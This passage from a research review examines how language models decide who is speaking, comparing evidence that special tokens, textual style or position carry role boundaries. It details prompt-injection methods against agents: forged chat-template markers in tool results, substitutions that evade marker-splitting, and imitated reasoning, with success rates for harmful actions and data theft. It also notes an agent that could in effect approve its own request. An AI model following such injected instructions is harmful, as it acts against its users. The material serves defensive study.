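*House of Cards* (2024) reports that a single beginning-of-sequence token triggered very large activations in Gemma 2 wherever it appeared in the text, which fits that family's dependence on the token. In another model, the token triggered them only at the start.

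Peng and colleagues ran the closest test of repeated markers. They placed one to eight beginning-of-sequence tokens before short texts and measured how well models predicted the text. For comparison, they removed the marker and repeated the text's own first token instead. Going from one copy to eight raised the loss as follows.

| Model | Increase in loss, repeated marker | Increase in loss, repeated ordinary token |
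|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.05 |

An increase of 0.70 doubles the perplexity. Repeated markers therefore disrupted prediction more than repeated words did, and took far fewer copies to do so than in Yona and colleagues' experiments. But all the copies were at the start of the input, where a run of markers is itself unusual, and Peng and colleagues did not check whether the models treated the text after them as a new document. They also did not test end-of-text tokens, the markers around chat turns, or whether a model still follows its instructions. Yona and colleagues' mechanism may help explain why repeated end-of-text tokens can affect refusals, but this is still an inference.

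## The view that special tokens carry the boundary

Special tokens are the only boundary cue that outside text should never be able to supply. Chat training places them only at true boundaries, so their vectors could come to reliably signal that a new message has begun. If so, a forged marker should influence a model much more when it is encoded as the reserved id than when the same characters are encoded as ordinary tokens. Ye and colleagues argue instead that models judge a text's source by its style.

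Forged boundaries can make models more likely to follow injected instructions. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) placed unwanted instructions in tool results, with and without the model's own chat template around them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as booking travel and making payments, the template raised the average injection success rate across six open models from 5.18% to 32.05%.

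This comparison changes both the template's visible characters and its reserved ids. In a follow-up, Chang and colleagues wrote the template in look-alike letters from other alphabets. The success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as with no template. The special-token view predicts this drop, but the look-alike letters also change the text.

### Identical text, different ids

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and chose how the tokenizer encoded each forged marker, which they could do because they ran open models on their own servers. Their main test cases come from InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs a user's request with a simulated tool result containing an unwanted instruction. Forged markers around the instruction make the tool result appear to end and a system message appear to begin. The injection succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool named in the instruction.

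They compared three versions of each case, which all decode to exactly the same characters:

- in the reserved version, the forged markers reach the model as reserved ids;
- in the ordinary version, they reach it as ordinary tokens;
- in the control, they keep their reserved ids, but the software cuts other words in the tool result into unusual pieces until the token count equals that of the ordinary version.

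The control is necessary because splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens, and the extra tokens alone might affect the model. It is also a cautious choice. The control contains pieces the tokenizer would never produce, while the ordinary version uses the tokenizer's standard pieces. If the model handles those unusual pieces poorly, the control's success rate should fall, making the difference look smaller than it is.

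The gap is then:

gap = success rate with reserved ids (control) − success rate without them (ordinary version).

For Llama-3.1-8B, with instructions to take a harmful action, the two rates were 97.8% and 39.7%, each measured over 400 cases. The reserved version without extra tokens succeeded in 98.2% of cases, so the extra tokens made almost no difference.

The researchers used 400 cases for each of two kinds of instruction, one to take a harmful action and the other to send out the user's data. Besides Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, they tested GLM-4.5 from Z.ai and Seed-OSS-36B from ByteDance. They ran every comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table also includes a version without markers, which labels the roles with plain words such as "System:".

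| Model | Injected instruction | Reserved ids (control) | Ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
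| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 (not significant) |

In three of the four model families, the reserved ids added 39 to 66 points. On Llama and Seed-OSS, forged markers written in ordinary tokens did worse than plain-word labels, so the template gave the instruction no advantage without its reserved ids.

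These gaps remained large when the setup changed. Splitting words right beside the forged marker, instead of further away, noticeably reduced the gap only on Llama, where it still exceeded 40 points. Running Llama with different software changed the gap by 0.2 points, and two other arrangements of forged markers gave gaps of 55 and 62 points on the same model.

The role name mattered less than the marker before it. When the forged message was labeled as coming from the user instead of the system, the gap changed by less than 3 points on Llama and Qwen3-8B. The reserved id therefore seems to signal a new turn regardless of the speaker. On GLM-4.5, however, the gap for harmful actions fell from 59 to 34 points, because a forged user message in ordinary tokens succeeded about three times as often as a forged system message.

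### The marker's text on Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B does not fit the pattern. Its forged markers kept nearly all their effect as ordinary tokens, and were about 50 points more successful than plain-word labels. To test whether the spelling was responsible, Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each forged marker in the ordinary-token version, which left the length and token count unchanged. Success on Qwen3-8B fell by 39 points. On the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, the change made a difference of 10 points or less. Qwen3-8B evidently responds to the written form of its own markers, even when they are made of ordinary tokens.

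Its 8-point gap is also less stable than the others. Only one of three 400-case samples gave a significant gap in every run, although a test on all 510 available cases gave a significant gap of 7 points. Two other arrangements of the forged markers gave gaps of 19 points and about zero.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. With this reasoning switched off, success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved ids rose slightly, widening the gap from 8 to 50 points. The gap for data theft grew from almost zero to 26 points, and the gap for harmful actions on Qwen3-32B grew from 18 to 35.

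Zhan and colleagues infer that a reserved id makes the model immediately treat what follows as a new turn, whereas with ordinary tokens the model has to work this out from the text. The unchanged success with reserved ids supports this inference, because if switching off reasoning had simply made the model worse at calling tools, both versions should have succeeded less often. On GLM-4.5, too, switching off reasoning reduced successes by at least 60% for the versions without reserved ids and by no more than 16% for those with them.

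This makes Qwen3-8B a partial exception. It responds to the reserved id much as the other models do, but it also has a second, slower way to recognise the marker, which hides most of the difference in normal use.

### Replacing one vector

The model turns every token id into a learned vector before the first layer, so an experimenter can skip the tokenizer and supply the vectors directly. Zhan and colleagues took the reserved version of 510 harmful-action cases and changed only the vectors at the forged markers, keeping all token positions the same.

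| Vector at each forged marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| That of an unrelated special token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| That of the most similar ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Comparison: marker split into ordinary tokens | 78.2% | 39.8% |

The most direct evidence for the view comes from an experiment that changes the model's input instead of looking for a correlation. On Llama, replacing the marker's vector with the average of its pieces' vectors cut success by 40 points, with no change in length or layout. The differences on Qwen3-8B are too small to support much on their own.

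The unrelated special token worked nearly as well as the correct turn markers, so the effect is not specific to those markers. This token was end-of-text on Qwen3 and a marker for built-in tools on Llama, and neither means that a new speaker has begun. Perhaps the models need only a vector of roughly the right kind in that position, and the role name and line break after it provide the remaining information. The experiment did not vary the role name or line break, so this is a guess.

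The vector does not have to belong to a special token either. On Llama, substituting the most similar ordinary token restored the full effect, so splitting forged markers does not stop an attacker who searches for such tokens. The same substitution failed on Qwen3-8B, possibly because the closest ordinary token has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to the turn-start marker, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

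In a related test, the researchers compared different ways of splitting the same marker into ordinary pieces, some of which gave an average vector closer to the reserved one than others. Using the closest split instead of the most distant one added 12 points on Qwen3-8B, 17 on Qwen3-32B and nothing on Llama. Restoring the reserved id added a further 43, 18 and 47 points respectively, so an average of several vectors is evidently a poor substitute for a single reserved vector.

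### What chat training adds

If the vector's influence comes from chat training, it should have little or no effect on a base model. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models, each a base model and the chat model trained from it. Base models don't end their turns, so the researchers could not score their replies as tool calls. Instead, they supplied the opening of a tool call and compared the model's logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, for continuing with the attacker's tool or the user's.

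The gap is now the attacker's lead over the user's tool with reserved ids, minus its lead without them.

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

A logit difference of x multiplies the odds by *e*^x, so in the Qwen3-8B chat model the reserved ids roughly double the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's (*e*^0.68 ≈ 2). In Qwen3-1.7B they multiply those odds by about 2,500. The reserved markers did not clearly raise the odds in any base model, and they lowered them in two. Chat training did not significantly change the effect of the extra tokens, so the change from base to chat models concerns the markers themselves.

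The gap is in the same direction in all three pairs, but its size is hard to interpret. Seed-OSS has the smallest gap in logits and one of the largest in actual tool calls. One possible reason is that the researchers opened the tool call in Qwen3's format for every model, and Seed-OSS uses a different one.

These results indicate that models learn to give the markers weight even though the wording of ordinary chat data usually reveals the source too.

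Research on another model family also points to the special tokens. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They broke both models' activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Of the features found only in the chat model, 40% were active mainly on chat template tokens.

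They then tested how much those positions matter. They took the base model's activations from a middle layer, replaced them with the chat model's at the template tokens only, and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the replacement removed roughly half the difference between this hybrid model's predictions and the chat model's.

Much of what chat training adds is therefore located at the markers. But by the middle layers, attention has already brought information from the surrounding text into those positions, so Minder and colleagues' result does not show that the marker's own vector is the source of the behaviour. That makes the replacement experiment on Llama stronger evidence for this view.

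### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent scores a single step, but an agent that calls the wrong tool may still fail to achieve the attacker's goal. Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, which runs whole tasks over many turns and counts an injection as successful only if the agent has achieved that goal by the end. Across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

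Tests on a second set of tasks added two more models. Llama-3.1-8B, tested only on banking tasks, had a success rate of 19.1% with reserved ids and 6.7% without. Seed-OSS's rate was 4 to 15 points higher with reserved ids, depending on the type of task. Success was higher with reserved ids for all ten combinations of model and task type in this set, and for six of them the difference was significant in every run.

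These gaps are smaller partly because the injections succeed less often even with reserved ids. On some tasks that success rate was below 5%, and the gap cannot exceed it. The proportional effect is still large, since the ordinary encoding cut successful injections by about two thirds on Llama's banking tasks. Llama completed the user's own task at a similar rate in each version, between 21% and 27%, so the injections did not fail merely because the agent had stopped working.

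### A contrary result

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had found that splitting the forged markers into single characters had almost no effect. On Qwen3-8B, the probability of the injected tool call fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets around the markers reduced it to 0.05%. They concluded that the model responds to anything shaped like a tag and does not need particular special tokens.

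Zhan and colleagues reply that this measure could not have fallen much in the cases Deng and colleagues selected, where the template worked and a plain instruction failed. When Zhan and colleagues selected their own Qwen3-8B cases the same way, they got nearly the same result, a drop from 99.998% to 99.860%. Every selected case had started above 99%. On Llama, where fewer than half the cases started that high, the average probability fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

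They also let Qwen3-8B write its replies freely, and there the single-character split lowered success by 54 points compared with a control of equal length. The two measures can differ this much because, in Zhan and colleagues' version, the researchers supply the opening of a tool call and record which tool the model names, so a model that would have made no call still has to name one. In the experiment without reasoning, most of the successes Qwen3-8B lost were cases where it made no tool call.

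The rerun may not be an exact copy, because Deng and colleagues at one point describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens the call. But the 54-point drop does not depend on which description is right, and it measures what an agent does, so it is good evidence that the encoding matters on Qwen3-8B too.

Deng and colleagues were still partly right about Qwen3-8B. The visible form of a marker accounts for most of the injection's success on that model, provided that the marker is split into its standard pieces. Splitting it into single characters instead lowered the success rate by 47 points. On Llama, the same change raised the success rate by 11 points.

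### Closed models and true boundaries

The fixed-text comparison used only models with public weights, and the researchers controlled the tokenizer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tokenizers and accept only text, so an outsider cannot send the same characters in both encodings, and the size of the gap in those companies' models is unknown.

Forged markers can nevertheless work as ordinary text in closed models. Edelman and colleagues gave six closed models the same AgentDojo tasks both as a genuine user request and inside a tool result, after forged markers and an invented exchange. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when they came from the user and 47.8% when they came from the tool result. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest relative drop of the six models, from 34.8% to 22.0%.

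This result is compatible with the finding by Zhan and colleagues that forged markers are less effective as ordinary text, although Edelman and colleagues present it as a correction. Zhan and colleagues measured how much a reserved id adds to one fixed forgery, while Edelman and colleagues measured how well a more elaborate forgery works without one. The second result rules out the strictest form of the special-token view, in which a model accepts a new turn only after a special token. It does not show how much of the effect comes from the forged markers, because the invented exchange also sounded like a conversation with the user.

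The fixed-text comparison also tests only false boundaries. It shows that a reserved id can strengthen a forged boundary, but every version of a case has the same true markers around the tool result, so the experiment does not measure how well a model would find the true boundaries without their special tokens.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied genuine role labels while keeping the words the same. They planted a false claim in a model's own reasoning, then repeated it word for word under another role. When a wrong piece of arithmetic appeared only in its reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected it. The model did so in 60% of cases when the claim was repeated in a user message, 87% when it was repeated in a memory block in the system message, and only 3% when it was repeated in a tool result.

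Each condition had just 30 cases, and the original version did not repeat the claim, though repetition alone could draw attention to the error. The differences between the user, memory and tool versions are more informative, since all three repeat the claim. They show that a label can change how a model treats identical words, but the role name changes along with the special tokens. Chen and colleagues also found that the improvement did not require a distinctive token for the tool role, so the ordinary words in a label may account for part of the improvement.

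## The view that models judge the speaker by how the text sounds

In most conversations, a reader can tell who wrote a message from its words alone. Users ask for things, tools return tables and web pages, and a reasoning model's chain of thought has a clipped style. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer where a text came from mainly by using such differences, along with explicit claims about who is speaking, and that these cues outweigh the tags, meaning everything a chat template writes around a message, both special tokens and role names. In their summary for the conference that published the paper, they write that models identify the speaker "based on how text sounds, not where it actually comes from".

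Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, use the term "role confusion" for the mistakes that result when models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. They compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from speech and clothes instead of checking an ID, which works as long as the stranger isn't in disguise.

Training gives some reason to expect models to judge the speaker by how the text sounds, since ordinary chat data does little to make them depend on the tags that mark each speaker. Charles Ye, commenting online as charlescye, also suspects that models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining. Most dialogue in pretraining text has no special tokens, so wording and plain labels such as "User:" are the main cues there.

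### How the probes isolate the effect of tags

Ye and colleagues trained the role probes described earlier on web text. For each model, they used 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens and made five copies of each, one wrapped in the tags for system messages and the others in those for user messages, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool output. The five copies contain the same words, so only the tags can help the probe predict the role. For each token, the probe outputs a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role the token's "userness" and name the other scores in the same way.

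In many chat templates, the reasoning sits inside the assistant's message and the answer always comes after it, so a probe could learn to detect a passage's position instead of its tags. To place a passage where an answer would go, the researchers filled the reasoning section with random text of varying length and discarded that text's activations. They also put matching filler before the tags in the other copies of the passage, so that position no longer indicated the role.

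Each probe had to pass two checks before it was used. It had to identify the tags around web text it had not seen, and the roles in real conversations with correct tags. The first check matters to the argument because it shows that the model registers the tags. When the text has no speaker of its own, the tags change the activations enough for a probe to tell them apart, so the dispute is about text that already sounds like a particular speaker.

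### One conversation, tagged in three ways

The first tests used gpt-oss-20b and a two-turn conversation in which a user asks how to grow tomatoes. Ye and colleagues measured the activations with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside one pair of user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Tags in the input | Reasoning text, scored as reasoning | User text, scored as user | Assistant's answers, scored as assistant |
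|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the tags hardly changed the scores. In the third version the tags labelled everything as user text, yet the reasoning averaged only 2% userness and the assistant's answers 1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature for "this is my reasoning", which the style activates more strongly than the tags do.

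The tests do not isolate style in the everyday sense. All three versions keep the turns in their original order, so a passage of reasoning still follows a question and precedes an answer. Ye and colleagues also define style to include a text's meaning as well as its grammar and vocabulary. "How the text sounds" therefore means nearly everything about a message except its tags.

### The same test on four models

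The result from a single conversation could be a fluke, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. They kept the human messages from two public collections and had each model write new replies, so that the assistant's text would be in its own voice. They compared the scores under correct tags with the scores when tool tags enclosed the whole conversation. The second setup resembles a prompt injection hidden in a tool result.

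| Model | Userness of user text, user tags | Userness of user text, tool tags | Toolness of user text, tool tags | Assistantness of answers, assistant tags | Assistantness of answers, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (Nvidia) | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
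| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The userness of user text under tool tags stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have been close to zero if tags decided the matter. The answers kept even more of their original score. The pattern was similar from the early layers to the late ones, so the model does not first classify text by style and then correct the classification in later layers.

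The tags still had some effect. The toolness of user text was at most about 5% with user tags and between 9% and 20% with tool tags.

The effect of style was weaker in a setting closer to real use. When Ye and colleagues hid a user-style command in each of 100 web pages that an agent fetched, the command averaged 51% userness and 33% toolness. The effect may have been weaker because the rest of the page sounded like tool output, whereas nothing inside the tool tags did in the four-model test.

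### Plain claims about the speaker

How a command sounds cannot be the only cue, because the same words can score differently depending on the surrounding text. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed command in Wikipedia articles, which gpt-oss-20b received as tool output, and varied only the frame around the command. Of their 212 frames, 73 stated the source in plain words, 42 copied message headers from other models' chat formats, 67 were small variations on such headers, and 30 gave no hint about the source. They measured the userness of the command's words only, not of the frame or the article.

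Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by userness. Frames that presented it as tool output clustered at the low end. Each token can attend to earlier text, so a sentence about the source can change the activations of later words, as a real tag does. Frames that used other models' formats are also informative, because gpt-oss-20b's developers never trained it to treat those headers as its own boundaries.

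Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Readable Before Actionable*, but made no claim about the speaker. They put a command in a user message, after a request either to carry it out or to summarise it, and put quotation marks around the command in half of the prompts. They trained a probe to tell instructions from material to be summarised, then tested it on prompts that reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role.

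They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. The model evidently infers from the surrounding request whether a command is an instruction or data, which supports Ye and colleagues' point that context in ordinary words can serve the same function as a tag. Because every prompt was a single user message, the experiment does not show what happens when context and tags conflict.

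The same process can go wrong without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes, in its own reply, something that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent that needs permission before it acts could in effect approve its own request this way.

### Rewording the same argument

To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite a text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic phrasing. Across six OpenAI models, the models trusted text that imitated their reasoning as they trust their own reasoning, and rewording that text in another style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

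The probe scores moved in the same direction. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations scored an average of 79% as reasoning even though they were inside user messages, while the model's genuine reasoning scored 68%. After rewording, the imitations scored 29% as reasoning and 63% as user text. The original imitations probably scored higher than genuine reasoning because they exaggerate its mannerisms.

Changing one feature at a time gave a rough ranking of the cues. Replacing the first-person plural pronouns lowered the score only slightly, from 79% to 75%. Replacing five characteristic two-word phrases lowered it to 60%, and turning clipped fragments into ordinary sentences lowered it to 42%.

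One of the cues was the absence of a space before a word. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so if its first word is "The", no space precedes it. This version of the word has a different token id from the one used mid-sentence, and on its own it strongly raised the reasoning score, while the usual version did not. The model has apparently learned to associate the missing space with the marker. This cue is more about boundaries than style, although ordinary text can reproduce it.

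The score for an imitation started low and climbed as the passage went on, as expected of an inference from accumulating evidence. Zhan and colleagues inferred that reserved ids, by contrast, have an immediate effect.

Another kind of experiment also suggests that models recognise their own text partly by its appearance. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models notice when somebody else has written the text in the assistant's turn. Many did better than chance, but partly because of superficial cues. In one set-up, the software had accidentally left hidden tags in messages by GPT-5.2. An Opus model mentioned those tags when judging who had written the messages, and removing them changed the results.

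Ye and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted imitations of their reasoning, apparently because they distrusted reasoning that did not sound like their own. If so, these models have become better at judging style but still do not rely on the tags to identify the speaker.

The rewording result is strong evidence that style affects behaviour, but weaker evidence about why, because a rewritten paragraph differs from the original in many ways at once. Some of those differences could make an argument less persuasive regardless of who seems to have written it. charlescye concedes that other explanations are therefore harder to rule out than in the experiment with the fixed command.

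### Whether a shared score means a shared representation

The conclusion that the model treats style and tags as the same thing is less secure than the finding that both raise the same score. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one weighted sum per role, and very different vectors can have the same sum. If a probe's weights are (1, 1), the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 2, but a later layer could easily tell them apart. Ye and colleagues narrow their claim accordingly in a footnote, saying that the two features are the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

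The probe may instead measure how strongly the model predicts reasoning-like text, rather than the source of the text. Language models learn to predict the vocabulary of reasoning inside reasoning tags, so wrapping an advertisement in those tags could shift the model's activations towards such words. Real reasoning would cause the same shift with or without tags, since more reasoning usually follows. In that case, the model could still represent the true tags elsewhere. The three tagging tests cannot distinguish this explanation from Ye and colleagues'.

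A smaller complication is that the second check on the probes may have favoured those that respond to style, even though the training text gave them nothing to learn about style. Probes had to succeed on real conversations, where style and tags agree, so responding to style was an advantage.

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b using one consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction as the original. Mogford then compared the activations for imitated reasoning with those for the reworded version, and found that about 95% of the difference lay outside the directions that the probe reads. Rewording may therefore have made the imitations less successful by changing something other than the role the model perceived. It may equally have changed many things that didn't affect the outcome, which would account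 for much of the 95%.

Mogford also altered the activations directly to test whether what the probe measures affects the model's behaviour, but the results were inconclusive. One method was too weak to change behaviour even along a direction chosen to change it. The other changed behaviour, but so did random alterations of the same size. In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature and not the vector that drives its behaviour. He added that his team's early attempts to control behaviour through such directions had looked promising but had not proved robust.

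A feature can also be readable before it has much influence. Yu and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could distinguish instructions from data several layers before the distinction strongly affected which tool the model chose. They took the component of the activations along the probe's direction from one prompt and inserted it into another. Doing this at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice of tool, but at layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. A middle-layer score, like those in the gardening test, is therefore an uncertain guide to what the model will eventually use.

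### Inputs unlike those in training

Removing or replacing the tags also creates inputs that chat training never includes. A conversation with no tags looks more like a transcript in the pretraining data, where it is sensible to infer the speakers from their words. The second tagging test therefore shows that style is enough for the model to recover the roles when it has no other cues, but not that the model ignores tags when they are present.

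The versions with false tags put the two in conflict. The problem is that they look the same to a model as an old chat that somebody has pasted in for comments. In that case, the user supplied all of the text and a model wrote part of it. A good reader would keep track of both facts, but the probe has to divide 100% among its roles and has no option for "reasoning, quoted by the user".

This division can also hide the effect of a tag. When a token scores 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, its reasoning total is higher than its user total by about 3.75, the natural logarithm of 85/2. Suppose the user tags had added 2 to the user total. Without them, userness would have been about 0.3% instead of 2%. The change in the total is large, but both percentages are close to zero on a scale from 0 to 100%.

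These objections weaken the tests as a description of ordinary conversations, where tags and style agree. They matter less for prompt injection, because an attacker deliberately makes tags and style conflict, and the tests need to measure how the model responds to such unfamiliar combinations.

Changing only the tags while keeping the words the same is a more direct test of whether tags matter. Results from such tests count against the strict version of the view, that tags hardly matter. In most of the model families that Zhan and colleagues tested, forged markers worked far better as reserved ids than as ordinary tokens, and how the text sounds can't explain that gap.

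*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a role effect that does not involve forged markers. All nine models tested on arithmetic were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a tool than the same answer from a user. The models gave a user's answer more weight when the user described a computation, while changing the tool's name made little difference. These results fit a weaker version of Ye and colleagues' view, in which style and plain claims can override tags but the tags still matter.

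### How far the probe results extend

Ye and colleagues list two main limits. They probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a linear probe assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the activations. They defend this assumption by noting that tags, imitation and plain claims all raise the same scores, and that the scores predict whether an injection will succeed. The second reason is stronger, because the first relies on the overlap whose meaning is in dispute.

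Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, extended the method to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used the probes to separate prompts containing injections from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma. These results are moderate, and the study is not a close replication because it scored how much the text resembled a system message rather than a user message. They also warn that results like these can depend strongly on the prompt template.

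Edelman and colleagues are more critical of how the probes were built. They re-created the single-message training on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, tried more than 100 configurations on each, and kept the best. Even those probes were clearly worse at spotting forged user messages than probes trained on whole mock conversations, and Edelman and colleagues call the single-message version "an inconsistent interpretability tool". Isolated training messages contain no change of speaker, whereas in a real conversation the activations of each message also reflect the messages before it. This makes the exact percentages less trustworthy, including the small differences between models, but it does not overturn the four-model result, where the observed userness is too far from zero to blame on a somewhat noisy probe.

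## The view that order and position decide which instruction counts

The system message nearly always comes first in a conversation, so a model that gave most weight to the opening text would usually obey the developer. It would appear to respect roles without identifying them, and training on ordinary chat data does little to discourage this. Researchers have tested the idea by moving instructions without changing their wording.

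### What fine-tuned models learned instead of roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that earlier research on prompt injection put hostile instructions only in user messages, in both training and testing, so a model could pass by recognising hostile wording regardless of its source. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built to teach the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages telling it to decline certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The fine-tuned model declined 99.8% of the time when a sentence cancelling the restriction appeared in the user's message, and 99.2% of the time when it appeared in the system message. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the sentence's source.

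To study roles separately from attack wording, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message sets a task and the user's text is only the input to that task. In one example, the system message tells the model to classify a question by the kind of answer it expects, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The researchers then tested the model on a different task, in which the system message tells it to check a password and the user's message tries to get around the check.

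Training improved the results, but the model had partly learned to identify roles by the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. They then added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that ignored the user's text. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 33% to 96% on one of the two hardest sets and from 33% to 72% on the other.

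The retrained model still relied on how close text was to the start of the input. Putting general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction made the model much more likely to follow the user, while putting them afterwards did less harm. In a simplified test, where the user's message tries to make the model start its reply with a certain word, putting such sentences first cut the model's success rate at resisting from 100% to below 50%.

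Those sentences carry meaning of their own, so Wang and colleagues also varied the distance alone. In one test they inserted blank filler before the password instruction. In another they raised only the position numbers, which the model uses to determine how far apart tokens are. In both tests, the further the instruction seemed to be from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The second test is especially convincing because it changes no tokens in the input.

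Wang and colleagues suspect that attention sinks make models good at identifying the opening tokens, whereas turn markers are rare in pretraining data. But a sink usually forms only on the first token, so it does not explain why the effect grows gradually with distance.

### A gap in the position numbers

Their remedy makes position a better guide to the role. Software normally numbers the tokens consecutively. If the last system token has position k, the remedy gives the first user token the position

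k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1, and numbers the following tokens from there. With d = 512 and a system message that ends at position 8, the user's message starts at position 521. Distances within each message stay the same, and fine-tuning accustoms the model to the gap. The software assigns the numbers, so nothing a user types can move the user's text to the other side of the gap.

The table shows the share of attacks resisted after training on the original examples, without the swapped ones. The attacks come from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. For comparison, the researchers tried adjusting the vectors of the turn markers during fine-tuning.

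| Model | Attacks | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adjusted markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gandalf, summarising | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tensor Trust, gaining access | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gandalf, summarising | 99% | 99% | 99% |
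| Gemma 2 9B | Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tensor Trust, gaining access | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against attempts to extract the prompt, and it lowered one Llama result by 5 points. Adjusting the markers changed little. The gap also reduced the harm from sentences inserted before the key instruction, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks by 1 to 2 points. These tests used one system message followed by one user message, so they do not show how the method would work in a long conversation with many changes of speaker.

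### What a message boundary changes

Models fine-tuned by researchers on a few thousand examples may not behave like released models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 released models with public weights from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning on and off, which made 26 configurations and produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

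The study's 1,080 scenarios each contain up to five conflicting instructions about matters such as which tool to call first or where to write a file. An instruction's source normally determines its position, its role and any label that introduces it, such as "Operator policy for this deployment". The study keeps the instruction's wording fixed and varies how it reaches the model. A program checks which instruction the reply followed. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below cover only decided replies, those that followed one of the competing instructions.

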